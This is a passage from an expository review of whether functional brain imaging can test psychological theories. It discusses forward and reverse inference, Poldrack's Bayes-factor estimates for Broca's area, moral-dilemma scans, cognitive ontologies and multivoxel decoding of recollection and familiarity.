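Later studies linked the frontal activity to decisions. They linked familiarity to a fall in activity in the perirhinal cortex (part of the temporal lobe), and recollection to a rise in the hippocampus and parts of the parietal cortex. Confidence did not seem to affect the perirhinal signal. Henson thought these results again favoured two memory processes, because the researchers had controlled for decision processes.

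Page was less convinced by the new location for familiarity. The perirhinal signal seemed to respond to old words whether people remembered them or merely knew them, so the original crossover, in which one region responded more to "know" and the other more to "remember", had disappeared. Two regions can respond differently to a single scale of memory strength if one levels off at moderate strength and the other responds only when memories are strong. Psychologists were still debating the nature of recollection in 2013, when *Using fMRI to Constrain Theories of Cognition* presented it as an example of how scans could help.

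The exchange made the theories more specific, but the researchers changed the bridging assumption at the same time. They first linked the right frontal region to familiarity and then to checking.

### Attention and working memory

Carlo Umiltà's example was attention, which people can direct deliberately (endogenous attention) or a sudden event can capture (exogenous attention). According to one theory, a single cognitive system governs both kinds, and according to the other, each has its own system. Roe reports that imaging had shown that deliberate attention activates an upper network in the parietal and frontal lobes, while captured attention activates a lower one. Umiltà took this as support for two systems.

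Coltheart objected that these were theories about the brain. He said that replacing "cognitive system" with "brain system" throughout Umiltà's paper would change nothing. Roskies answered that this was like calling a statement about whales a statement about octopuses because it would be about octopuses if the word were swapped. The original theories were about cognition, and her general assumption linked them to the scans.

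Coltheart also complained that neither theory described how attention works. Roskies conceded that this was perhaps strictly true, and proposed reading the theories as claims about whether the two kinds of attention are functionally similar or different. A scan can provide evidence about claims this vague, but even a clear result doesn't show what either system does.

The working-memory example, from Edward Smith and John Jonides, had a different weakness. They found that people used different brain regions to keep verbal and spatial information in mind, which seemed to support the theory that separate cognitive systems handle the two. Coltheart argued that this theory would have survived even if the regions had been the same, so no result could have contradicted it.

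Roskies's general assumption answers this objection, because it implies that activity in the same regions would have counted against separate systems. But Coltheart had also said that nobody defended a single system for verbal and spatial working memory. Roskies accepted that this example therefore did not meet Coltheart's challenge. The example showed only that a scan could in principle favour one such theory over another.

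### Different regions without different functions

Page attacked the assumption behind these inferences with an example from hearing. Tones of different frequencies activate different parts of the auditory cortex, which are arranged roughly in order of pitch. If a low tone is condition 1 and a high tone is condition 2, the patterns of activity differ in the way that forward inference requires, so the rule implies that the brain detects the two tones by processes that differ in at least one function. With a scanner of high enough resolution, the same would hold for every pair of tones that people can tell apart, and psychologists would have to accept a new function for each pair.

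Henson had replied that detecting a high frequency and detecting a low one could count as different functions. In Page's view, this makes the two conditions functionally distinct by definition, so no scan is needed to show that they are. Henson had also suggested that scans could distinguish two mechanisms for detecting pitch, one in which neurons tuned to particular frequencies form a map and one in which a single group of neurons becomes more active as pitch rises. Page thought Henson might be right about this, but only because both proposals specify the neurons and their arrangement, which few psychological theories do.

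The tone map is a problem for forward inference mainly when the two conditions use different stimuli, because the brain may process different material in different places even when the operation is the same. Comparisons of verbal and spatial working memory have this problem. The remember/know experiment largely avoids it because both answers concern studied words. But participants sorted those words themselves, by how they remembered them, so the two groups of words may have differed in other ways.

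Henson accepted that experiments must exclude such differences. For example, if people press one finger for "remember" and another for "know", half of them should use the fingers the other way round. He was less sympathetic to the objection that one condition is more difficult. Difficulty often results from the process being studied, so he thought critics should say what makes the condition difficult and how an experimenter could vary that separately.

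Regions can also become active without contributing to the task. Xavier Seron and Wim Fias discussed three theories of how people read numerals such as "27" aloud. People might always retrieve the number's meaning first, never do so, or do so only under some conditions. The intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, seems to represent the meanings of numbers, but activity there may not show which theory is right, because seeing "27" may bring its meaning to mind even if the reader doesn't need it to say "twenty-seven". All three theories would then be compatible with the region being active whenever people read numerals. Roe suggested instead studying whether people with damage to the region can still read numerals aloud, which would bear on whether they need the region to do so.

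A similar problem arises with words. Friedemann Pulvermüller proposed that hearing "run" activates areas involved in movement and hearing "rough" activates areas involved in touch. Page observed that even if this is so, nobody studying word recognition would conclude that listeners recognise the two words by different processes. Page also pointed out that the BOLD signal reflects a region's input more than its output. Since a region may need input to be switched off, activity could mean that the brain is using the region's function or suppressing it.

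Page's most telling example is an artificial network that models how people form the past tense of English verbs. English speakers add "-ed" to "jump", but have to learn that "bring" becomes "brought". Some psychologists think that people use a rule for regular verbs and stored associations for irregular ones, while others think that one mechanism handles both. Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a one-mechanism model, in which a single set of units connects speech input, meaning and speech output. Page imagined moving some of these units closer to the units for meaning and others closer to those for speech output, while keeping the overall pattern of connections. If each group then learned mainly from its neighbours, a scan might show two centres of activity, even though Joanisse and Seidenberg had designed the model with one mechanism.

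These examples do not show that location is useless. Page agreed that imaging can connect broad classes of functions with broad areas of the brain, but he doubted that this helps psychological theory. He asked readers to imagine being sent a spreadsheet that lists each stage of word production beside the brain area responsible for it. If the sender wrote the next day to say that the columns had been misaligned, he argued, the readers' understanding of how people produce words would not change.

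The spreadsheet objection works because the spreadsheet lists only where each function is. The objection would fail if the corrected columns showed that two stages shared an area, since that would be some reason to ask whether they were really two stages. Forward inference depends on whether locations are the same or different. Its weakness is that differences in location can have many causes besides a difference in function, as Page's other examples show.

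Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap rejected the idea of separable processes. They argued that every part of the brain affects every other part, so no experiment can change one component and leave the rest alone. Henson took this objection seriously, but noted that it would undermine behavioural experiments and studies of brain damage as much as brain scans. He also pointed out that cells are complex, interconnected systems, and that biologists began to understand them by isolating their parts.

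### The consistency fallacy

In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Coltheart later named the kind of error he had objected to in the working-memory study the consistency fallacy. Researchers commit it when they count data as support for a theory that no possible outcome of the experiment would have contradicted. If a theory is compatible both with activity in the same regions and with activity in different ones, finding either result doesn't support it.

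Coltheart applied the same standard to his own work. He is a leading advocate of the dual-route theory of reading, in which people pronounce words either by looking them up in a mental dictionary or by applying rules that turn letters into sounds. The theory includes no prediction about where the two routes are in the brain, and they could lie so close together that a scanner could not separate them. Since finding only one region would not have refuted the theory, finding two would not support it, and Coltheart declined to treat imaging data as evidence in its favor.

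His standard is stricter than necessary for comparing two theories. Suppose theory A gives result X a probability of 0.5 and theory B gives it 0.1. Observing X then multiplies the odds of A over B by five, although neither X nor not-X would have refuted A. Observing not-X would have counted slightly against A, because B gives that result a probability of 0.9. The fallacy is to claim support from X without admitting that not-X would have been some evidence against the theory. To apply this to reading, we would need to know how likely two separate regions would be if there were only one route, and psychologists don't agree on the answer.

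People often fail to report objects they were not attending to. One theory is that they never perceive the objects, and another is that they perceive them but instantly forget them. An experiment published by Geraint Rees and colleagues in 1999 could have contradicted either theory. As *interpretazione dati fMRI* describes the study, volunteers saw letters superimposed on pictures and attended to one or the other. Some letter strings were words and others were just consonants. If people perceive unattended words and then forget them, words and consonants should produce different brain activity even while people attend to the pictures. If they never perceive the words, there should be no difference.

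Words and consonants produced different activity in the left frontal and temporal lobes when the volunteers attended to the letters. The difference disappeared when they attended to the pictures. This favoured the theory that people do not perceive what they ignore. A missing difference is usually weak evidence, because the scanner may be too insensitive to detect it, but here the same method had detected it when people attended to the letters.

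Coltheart objected that in other experiments an ignored word does affect how people respond to the picture beneath it. Those tasks may have been easier, leaving people with attention to spare. His objection limits how far the finding applies, but the scans still fitted one theory better than the other under the conditions tested.

*Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (Tressoldi, Sella and colleagues, 2012) surveyed fMRI studies of cognitive functions published in eight journals between 2007 and 2011. According to *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013), the survey found that 89 per cent of the studies were designed to locate a cognitive process and 11 per cent to test a theory. In about half of the studies that tested a theory, the researchers committed the consistency fallacy, which means they claimed support because their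 results fitted the theory, without showing that the study could have produced results against it. About one study in twenty therefore tested a theory and avoided the fallacy.

Coltheart wrote the survey with colleagues including Umiltà, who had argued against him in 2006. The figures describe how researchers used scanners, so a low count does not show that scans cannot test theories. Many neuroscientists are interested in the brain's organisation for its own sake. Mather and colleagues knew of no comparable survey of behavioural studies, so it was unclear whether those did better.

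### The replies of 2013

Mather and colleagues replied to Coltheart in a special section of *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, listing four questions that fMRI can help to answer: which functions have specialised brain regions, whether a task engages a particular process, which stimuli the brain represents as alike or different, and whether two tasks use the same mechanisms. They argued that specialised regions matter to psychologists, regardless of location, because they suggest that the mind has a specialised mechanism. Researchers address the third question largely by analysing patterns of activity across many voxels.

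Their best example of detecting a process in a task is a 1999 study of attention by Kathleen O'Craven, Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher. Psychologists disagreed about whether people attend to locations, to features such as colour and motion, or to whole objects. The researchers showed volunteers a transparent face superimposed on a house, with one of them moving. The face and the house occupied the same place, so attention to a location would favour neither. If people attend to features, attending to the motion should increase activity in the region that responds to motion, but not in the regions that respond to faces or houses. If they attend to objects, attending to the motion of the house should also increase activity in the region that responds to houses.

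The results matched the prediction for objects. The study nearly fits Coltheart's template, because the theories make opposite predictions once both sides accept what the regions respond to, and researchers had established those responses separately. Coltheart had argued that such inferences need a region that performs only one function, and a function that occurs only in that region. The attention study requires only that the house region respond more to houses than to faces or motion under the conditions of the experiment, which a reader can check.

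Some of Mather and colleagues' examples of shared mechanisms are less secure. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton gave people a chance to cheat to find out whether honest people have to resist temptation. Those who stayed honest showed no more activity in regions involved in self-control than people who had no opportunity to cheat, while those who cheated showed more. Mather and colleagues took this as evidence that honesty does not depend on resisting temptation, at least in that task. But the argument relies on the absence of a difference, and on those regions being active whenever people resist temptation.

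In another example, scans showed that imagining the future engages the same brain networks as remembering the past. Because these networks work less well in older adults, researchers predicted that older adults would imagine the future in less detail, and a later behavioural study confirmed this. Researchers used scans to form the hypothesis but did not need them to test it, so the conclusion about older adults does not depend on any assumption linking a region to a function. This kind of contribution does not meet Coltheart's challenge, which is only about whether scans can decide between existing theories.

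Mather and colleagues also questioned whether behavioural data were any better at settling disputes. They cited a review by Anthony Greenwald of 13 prominent controversies from the 1950s to the early 1980s. Greenwald found that only one had clearly ended, and that neuroimaging had ended it. Mather and colleagues cite studies by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues for this, so the controversy was presumably the one over mental imagery. If so, Greenwald's verdict was premature, because researchers still disagree about what the visual cortex does during imagery. His count does suggest that critics are wrong to expect scans to settle disputes quickly when behavioural data seldom have.

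*Using fMRI to Constrain Theories of Cognition* argued more generally that scans give researchers additional measurements on which theories might differ. This is useful because theories with different core assumptions often predict the same behaviour, as Anderson had shown for pictures and propositions. Henson had made a related point about recognition memory. Someone who both recollects a word and finds it familiar gives only one answer, which may not show that separate processes contributed to it. A scan could detect those processes before they merge.

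An extra measurement helps decide between theories only if they predict different values for it. Page noted that psychologists could also record a volunteer's body temperature, but do not, because their theories make no predictions about it. He added that an hour of scanning cost about £1,000, roughly a hundred times what a volunteer in an ordinary experiment received.

Wixted and Mickes (2013), in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*, took a middle position, arguing that fMRI experiments are often well suited to testing theories that make clear predictions about brain activity, but that not every theory makes such predictions. Many other studies use a theory to interpret activity in a region, and those interpretations are no more reliable than the theory. Mather and colleagues objected that scans can help decide between theories even if the theories predict nothing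 about the brain, and cited the study of faces and houses. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because researchers in that study could get the missing prediction from what they knew about what the regions respond to.

### Predicting overlap instead of location

Brain scans can test a psychological theory by testing its claims about which tasks share processes. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* points out that theories rarely predict where activity will occur but nearly always imply which processes a task engages, and therefore how similar its activation map should be to those of other tasks. The researchers listed the processes that experts thought each of many tasks involved, and fitted a model linking these processes to brain activity. The model then predicted maps for tasks it had not been fitted to, in some cases accounting for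 nearly all the variation that could be explained.

If two theories disagree about which processes a task involves, researchers could in principle test which theory's description lets the model predict the map better. This avoids choosing a region after seeing the result. But a better prediction wouldn't establish that the experts divided the mind into the right processes, because a different list might predict the maps equally well. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* raises the related worry that concepts of cognition and the experiments used to study them tend to validate each other. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* proposes relating brain activity directly to behaviour, without assuming separate mental processes, on the grounds that imaging has not consistently located such processes across contexts.

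That pessimism fits some parts of the brain better than others. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* reports that nearly every typical adult has regions that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies, written text or speech sounds, and others that respond when people understand language or think about someone else's thoughts. Their exact position varies, so researchers have to find them in each volunteer. Some regions in the frontal and parietal lobes instead respond to many kinds of demanding task. This difference helps explain why the study of faces and houses produced a clearer answer than the studies of remembering and knowing, which relied partly on frontal and parietal activity that could reflect memory, checking or the effort of deciding.

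## Inferring a mental process from a region's activity

In the study of faces and houses, the researchers saw activity rise in a region that responds to houses and concluded that the volunteers' attention had spread to the house. Psychologists call this reverse inference because it goes from a region's activity to a mental process. Researchers can use forward inference to show that two conditions differ without identifying the processes involved, but to identify a process by reverse inference, they must assume something about what the region does.

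Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning and admitted contributing to it. In one of his examples, volunteers in a scanner could punish people who had let them down in an economic exchange. The striatum became active when they did, and because it also responds to rewards, the researchers concluded that punishing was rewarding. Another team found that the striatum was more active in rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that rats find suckling more rewarding.

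This inference is not deductively valid, because even if the striatum is active whenever a person feels rewarded, it may also be active at other times. Its activity can still be evidence of reward, just as clouds are evidence of rain even though they don't always bring it. Poldrack uses the example of clouds to show how strong such evidence is. If it rains on 20 per cent of days, clouds appear on 30 per cent, and it never rains without them, the chance of rain on a cloudy day is 0.2/0.3, or 67 per cent.

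For a brain region, Bayes's rule gives the probability of a process after activity has appeared. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of the process, given activity = prior odds × P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which Poldrack calls the Bayes factor. It can be large only if the region is rarely active without the process. A region that is active in 90 per cent of tasks that involve the process and 80 per cent of tasks that don't has a ratio of about 1.1. A region that is active in only 20 per cent of tasks that involve the process and 1 per cent of tasks that don't has a ratio of 20.

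### Counting studies of Broca's area

Poldrack estimated the ratio for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed the sounds and meanings of words. He then counted the comparisons with activity inside the cube, using the database's labels to separate those about language from the rest.

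| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 per cent). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is 2.3, and by a common convention a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. Someone who thought a task equally likely to involve language or not should, on seeing the cube active, become 69 per cent confident that it did.

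Activity in a smaller region was stronger evidence for a mental process. With a cube 4 mm wide, the Bayes factor was 4.5, which would raise a prior probability of 50 per cent to 82 per cent. The factor fell to 2.4 at 12 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. But when researchers say that Broca's area was active, they often mean a region with about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so 82 per cent is too high for the usual inference.

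The prior of 50 per cent may also make the inference look stronger than it is. Researchers usually turn to reverse inference to explain activity they didn't expect, in a task that wasn't designed to engage the process they infer. If the prior is 10 per cent, a Bayes factor of 2.3 raises it only to about 20 per cent. The absence of activity is even weaker evidence. Four-fifths of the language comparisons showed no activity in the 20 mm cube, so finding none would lower a prior of 50 per cent only to 47 per cent.

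### What the estimate depends on

The Bayes factor compares rates of activity, so it does not depend on how much of the database is about language. A simpler measure would be the share of comparisons with activity in the cube that were about language, which is 166 of 365, or 45 per cent. But if BrainMap had held twice as many language comparisons with the same rate of activity, that share would have been 63 per cent, although the region would have been no more specialised.

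The Bayes factor still depends on which other tasks are in the database. Suppose half of the non-language comparisons involved simple sights and movements and activated the cube 2 per cent of the time, while the other half involved demanding mental tasks and activated it 15 per cent of the time. The overall rate would be the 8.5 per cent that Poldrack found. But the Bayes factor would be more than 9 for a researcher deciding between language and simple movement. It would be only about 1.3 for one deciding between language and another demanding task, which is the kind of choice psychologists usually face.

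The control task can also make a region look less responsive to language than it is. If an experimenter compares sentences with lists of words, both conditions involve language, and the activity they share cancels out. The database then has a language comparison with no activity in the region.

Larger databases have made the rates easier to estimate. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack (2011) mapped how often each part of the brain was active across 3,489 studies. Some regions were active in more than 20 per cent of them, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was among the most often active. If few of the studies involve a process, its Bayes factor in such a region could not be much above 5, even if the process activated the region every time.

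The studies came from Neurosynth, a project that automatically extracts results from published papers and links them to words in their abstracts. Researchers can submit a region and receive a probability for each of about 3,000 terms. In the version of the decoder that *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile of the human intraparietal sulcus* describes, the software sets the prior for every term at 0.5, so that common terms have no advantage over rare ones. A score of 0.8 for "attention" therefore means a Bayes factor of 4, not an 80 per cent chance that the volunteers in a given experiment were paying attention. Some of the terms, such as "greater extent" and "relied", do not describe mental processes, and a word in an abstract is only a rough sign of what the volunteers were doing.

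### Emotion and rules in moral judgment

Philosophers have long discussed two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and most people approve of doing so. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people disapprove of this, although it would also kill one person to save five.

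Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, set out two explanations of why people sometimes depart from their general rule of saving the most lives. According to the emotion theory, the thought of using someone directly as a means causes a negative emotion, such as fear or disgust, which overrides the rule. According to the rule theory, a second rule, against using people in this way, overrides the first. On this theory, people may also feel upset, but the feeling does not determine their answer.

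Nathan and Del Pinal use two associative laws as bridging assumptions to compare the theories with scans. The first links negative emotion to the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The second links the use of rules to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, based partly on experiments in which people must name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. People who follow the instruction successfully show more activity in this region than those who fail.

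In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people considering 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. "Personal" dilemmas resembled the footbridge case and included taking one person's organs to save five others. "Impersonal" dilemmas resembled the diverted trolley and included keeping money from a lost wallet. A third set had no moral content, such as choosing between a bus and a train. Participants read each dilemma at their own pace and judged whether the proposed action was appropriate.

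Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in parts of the parietal lobe and the right middle frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to working memory. Nathan and Del Pinal took this as evidence for the emotion theory. They argued that the rule theory wrongly predicts that both kinds of moral dilemma will engage the areas for rule use equally.

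The published results support this conclusion less well than the summary suggests. The summary lists the amygdala among the regions that responded to personal dilemmas, but Greene and colleagues did not report activity there. They also could not obtain images of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, which some psychologists consider important for moral judgment. More seriously, the rule theory allows for emotion as a side effect, so activity in emotional areas cannot count heavily against it. The test between the theories therefore depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Part of this region, the right middle frontal gyrus, was less active for personal dilemmas in the first experiment but not in the second. The rule theory predicted no difference, but finding none with nine participants is weak evidence. The difference in the parietal lobe did recur, but the second bridging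 assumption does not cover that area.

In an additional test, five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words. Activity in the emotional areas from the main experiment did not differ significantly between the two kinds of word. Greene and colleagues concluded that merely reading emotional words could not explain their main result, but the test could also support doubts that activity in these areas indicates emotion.

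### The response times and later studies

The researchers also had evidence from response times. If people who approve of pushing the stranger have to overcome an emotion, they should take longer to answer. In the second experiment, participants did take longer to approve of personal harms than to disapprove of them, and they showed no such difference for the other dilemmas. Poldrack cited this finding as a way to strengthen a reverse inference, since behavioural evidence that a process is occurring raises its prior probability.

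In 2009, Jonathan McGuire, Robyn Langdon, Coltheart and Catriona Mackenzie reanalysed the response times. Some of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, and participants quickly rejected it. When those dilemmas were excluded, participants took no longer to approve of the harm than to disapprove of it. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted that the original response times did not support his theory.

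He argued that later studies did. By then the theory made a broader claim, that automatic emotion drives disapproval of harming one person to save several, while controlled reasoning drives approval. In a 2004 scanning study of difficult personal dilemmas, he and his colleagues had found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people approved than when they disapproved. In a 2008 experiment, giving people a second task at the same time slowed approval but not disapproval. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approved about five times as often as healthy people.

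The scans are the least specific of these findings, because the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is active in so many tasks. The other two come from changing a person's circumstances or from brain damage, and neither depends on inferring a process from a region's activity. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzed data from another experiment with similar methods and also defended the distinction between the two sorts of dilemma. That distinction is separate from the emotion theory because, as Greene pointed out, people could respond emotionally to the footbridge case for some reason other than the features his team had used to classify it.

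### Comparing rivals within one task

The philosopher Edouard Machery has defended reverse inference as a way to compare two hypotheses by how likely each makes the observed activity, rather than to estimate how probable a process is given that activity. This comparison requires no prior, and it can work even when a region has many functions, as long as the activity is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

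This method suits disputes between two psychological theories, but researchers must still supply the probabilities, and the ratio can favour one theory even when a better hypothesis has been left out. *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (Klein, 2012) proposes such a hypothesis for the moral dilemmas. Klein noted that moral decisions consistently activate a network that includes the posterior cingulate and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and that the same network is active when people imagine themselves in someone else's place. Personal dilemmas might require more of this imagining. If so, the activity that favoured emotion over rules as an explanation would not favour emotion over social imagination.

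Florian Hutzler defended the inference by restricting it to the task at hand. Its strength then depends on how often the region is active without the process in similar tasks, which may be much less often than in the database as a whole. Poldrack (2013) replied that this was a far narrower use of reverse inference than people usually discuss. He added that he had never considered reverse inference wholly fallacious, and regretted that reviewers had begun to dismiss papers for committing a "reverse inference fallacy".

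The restriction is useful only if researchers know which tasks are alike, and Klein gives an example in which they disagreed. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that an area of the visual cortex was more active when people saw faces than when they saw houses, and took it to be specialised for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but regarded recognising faces and recognising houses as two versions of one task, so they attributed the difference in activity to different demands on a single process. Restriction is even harder outside the laboratory, where no experimenter controls what the person is doing. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, a discussion of legal and social uses of scans, considers a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Anyone who infers from this pattern that a particular person is anxious has to rule out every other state that produces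 it.

### Whether the list of processes is right

All these calculations assume that "language", "emotion" and "working memory" are real and distinct processes. Researchers call a list of such processes a cognitive ontology. Poldrack thought BrainMap's was too coarse for strong inferences. For instance, it divided memory into explicit, implicit and working memory, which is of little use to a psychologist trying to distinguish recollection from familiarity.

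A finer list of mental processes could still be the wrong one. In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) imagines a researcher who secretly believes that Kant worked out the true psychology in the 1780s. Hermann scans people while they reflect on propositions, with careful controls, and finds consistent activity for Kant's faculty of judgment. He locates separate areas for judgments of quality and judgments of relation, then moves on to Kant's forms of space and time. When his colleagues demand behavioural evidence, he produces that too. His results are as rigorous as theirs, and they realise they might also have been Kantians if the history of psychology had gone differently.

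The story also applies to strong reverse inferences. Even if Hermann had Bayes factors of 100 for all his categories, Gessell would still deny that this made them real. Some brain activity will accompany any task a psychologist devises, so finding a neural correlate is a very easy test for a category to pass. Gessell concludes that psychologists should treat their categories as tools that suit some purposes better than others, and should not expect to discover a single true list.

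Gessell assumes, however, that Hermann's categories would serve all of researchers' purposes as well as current ones do. This assumption is part of the story, and experiments might not support it. Two tasks that Kant would group together could produce unrelated patterns of brain activity, and two that he would separate could produce the same pattern. Gessell accepts that brain data can help researchers choose between individual categories, but denies that the data can settle the choice between whole schemes, because researchers need some scheme to design the tasks and interpret the results.

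### Revising the list from data

In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed describing the functions of brain regions more abstractly. Part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responds to written words, and some researchers named it the visual word form area. But it also responds when people name pictures or colours, or read braille by touch. Price and Friston suggested that its function is "sensorimotor integration", which covers all these tasks, so that activity there would always indicate the same function.

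Klein objected that the inference becomes safe by becoming uninformative. Most of the cortex integrates perception and movement in some sense, and it is hard to think of a psychological theory that such activity would contradict. He compared the region to a piston in a diesel truck, which usually drives the wheels but slows them when the driver applies the engine brake. It is more useful to give both functions and say when each applies than to say that the piston controls the truck's speed, which is true of everything under the hood.

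Another approach is to test whether brain activity differs between the categories of mental process that psychologists distinguish. In 2010, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues took four supposed components of mental control from the literature: selecting a response, inhibiting one, switching between tasks, and working memory. They collected the activity reported for studies of each component in the BrainMap database and trained a classifier to tell the components apart. Most were fairly distinct, but task switching was much harder to distinguish from the others. Klein considered this a reason to drop task switching from the list, but the studies of it might have used tasks that also engaged the other components. The result does show that a category can do badly in this kind of test, which never happens with Hermann's approach.

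*The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* applies a related idea to 506 Neurosynth maps, each for one term. The researchers placed similar maps close together in a three-dimensional space, then tried to predict each map from its distances to the others. Their predictions were most accurate for "listening" and least accurate for "consciousness", and they took poor predictions as a sign that a function had not been defined or studied coherently. They could predict the functions of some regions well, including Broca's area. When they added 920 maps from other sources, their predictions for maps near well-studied functions had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 with the real maps.

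A term can be predictable because it picks out a real process, or because everyone who uses it runs much the same experiment. Some researchers avoid starting from terms by looking for structure in brain recordings made while people rest. Gessell discusses a 2017 study in which Shaojie Chen and colleagues found four networks this way and called them "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual". The names still came from earlier experiments with familiar categories, much as automatic labels for features in an artificial network come from concepts people already have. A more radical proposal is to set aside the standard terms and build a new list from the evolution of simple behaviour. Gessell thinks it is too early to judge this proposal.

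## Evidence from activity patterns and fitted models

Activity in a region that responds to many tasks is weak evidence for any one mental process, but the pattern of activity within the region may still differ between tasks. Suppose a region contains two voxels, which read 3 and 1 when people recollect a word and 1 and 3 when they judge its familiarity. The region's average activity is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two tasks, but the first reading minus the second is 2 for recollection and −2 for familiarity.

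### Decoding from many voxels

Researchers use classifiers to find such rules automatically. *Multivariate methods for tracking cognitive states* describes training classifiers to detect signs of a particular cognitive state that are spread over many voxels. A simple classifier multiplies each voxel's reading by a weight, adds the results and assigns the scan to one condition if the sum passes a cutoff. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the assignments match the experimenter's labels as closely as possible. With many voxels and few scans, it can find weights that fit random noise, so researchers measure accuracy on scans they left out of training.

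Decoding replaces one of the assumptions behind reverse inference with a measurement. Poldrack had to estimate from a database how often Broca's area was active without language. A researcher with a classifier can measure its error rate within the experiment, and the classifier only has to distinguish the conditions relevant to that experiment. Nathan and Del Pinal consider this the main advantage of patterns over locations. But the labels still have to be right, and the classifier will use any difference between the conditions, including differences in effort or speed that have nothing to do with the theory.

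One safeguard is to train the classifier in one situation and test it in another. Nathan and Del Pinal cite a classifier that still recognised speech sounds when volunteers heard them in new voices. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on scans of people who saw striped patterns without attending to them. The classifier could then predict which of two orientations people were holding in memory while they looked at a blank screen. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a similar test by Polyn and colleagues, who trained a classifier on scans of people studying items and applied it while they freely recalled those items. In the seconds before people named an item, their brain activity came to resemble their activity during study.

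### Recollection and familiarity

The word-recognition study that Nathan and Del Pinal describe depends on a classifier of this kind. One theory is that people recollect by default, and the other is that cues in the situation determine whether they recollect. People should be able to tell old words from new ones under either theory, so their ability to do so does not favour one over the other.

Response times provided a check on the labels. Volunteers took about 1.1 seconds to recognise a studied word when told to recollect, compared with 0.8 seconds when told to go by familiarity. The instructions therefore changed how people answered, but the classifier might have detected the faster responses rather than the change of process.

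In the next stage the volunteers chose for themselves how to answer. Someone who had studied "rats" might see "rats", "rat" or an unrelated word, and was supposed to accept only "rats". Because "rat" feels almost as familiar as "rats", rejecting it usually requires recollecting that the studied word was plural. The 24 volunteers accepted 86 per cent of studied words, 29 per cent of words switched between singular and plural, and 8 per cent of unrelated words.

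The researchers searched the brain, one small sphere of 33 voxels at a time, for places where the classifier's output was related to these answers. They found one in the right supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe. In the four seconds before a switched word appeared, the pattern there was closer to the recollection pattern when people went on to reject the word than when they wrongly accepted it. This similarity differed little between studied words that people recognised and ones they missed. Average activity in the same place showed no significant effect.

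This makes it more plausible that the classifier was tracking an effort to recollect. The pattern could not be a response to a word that had not yet appeared, and general alertness should also have helped people recognise the studied words.

Nathan and Del Pinal choose between the theories using studied words that people correctly accepted, for which the classifier found signs of both processes. How strongly this mixture favours the theory that cues determine which process people use depends on the classifier's errors. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, it would label 20 per cent of the trials as familiarity even if people always recollected, so only a larger share would count against the default theory. The classifier also gave a graded measure of which instructed condition a pattern resembled more, and a person may use both sources of information at once. Both theories also assume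 that there are two processes. Weidemann and Kahana (2018) disputed this in *Dynamics of brain activity reveal a unitary recognition signal*, after applying classifiers to electrical recordings of brain activity.

### Information the brain may not use

A classifier can find information in brain activity that the brain never uses. If a cash register's drawer rattled more loudly after larger sales, an engineer with a microphone could learn to estimate the total from the rattle, but the register doesn't use the rattle to add. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues distinguished decodable information from information the brain uses, and in 2019 Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein raised this objection to decoding.

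A pattern related to memory may not indicate the process a researcher has in mind. In *Recollection, familiarity, and cortical reinstatement* (2009), researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the brain activity produced by different ways of studying, then applied them during a recognition test. The patterns from the study phase returned both when people recollected and when they relied on familiarity. The return of a pattern is therefore not enough to produce the experience of recollecting, and inferring recollection from it would sometimes be wrong.

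One reply is to test whether the decoded information predicts what people do. It did in the supramarginal gyrus, which is better evidence than the decoder's accuracy in telling the instructed blocks apart. But it doesn't show that the brain used the pattern, because a decision to try harder, made elsewhere in the brain, could have changed both the pattern and the answer.

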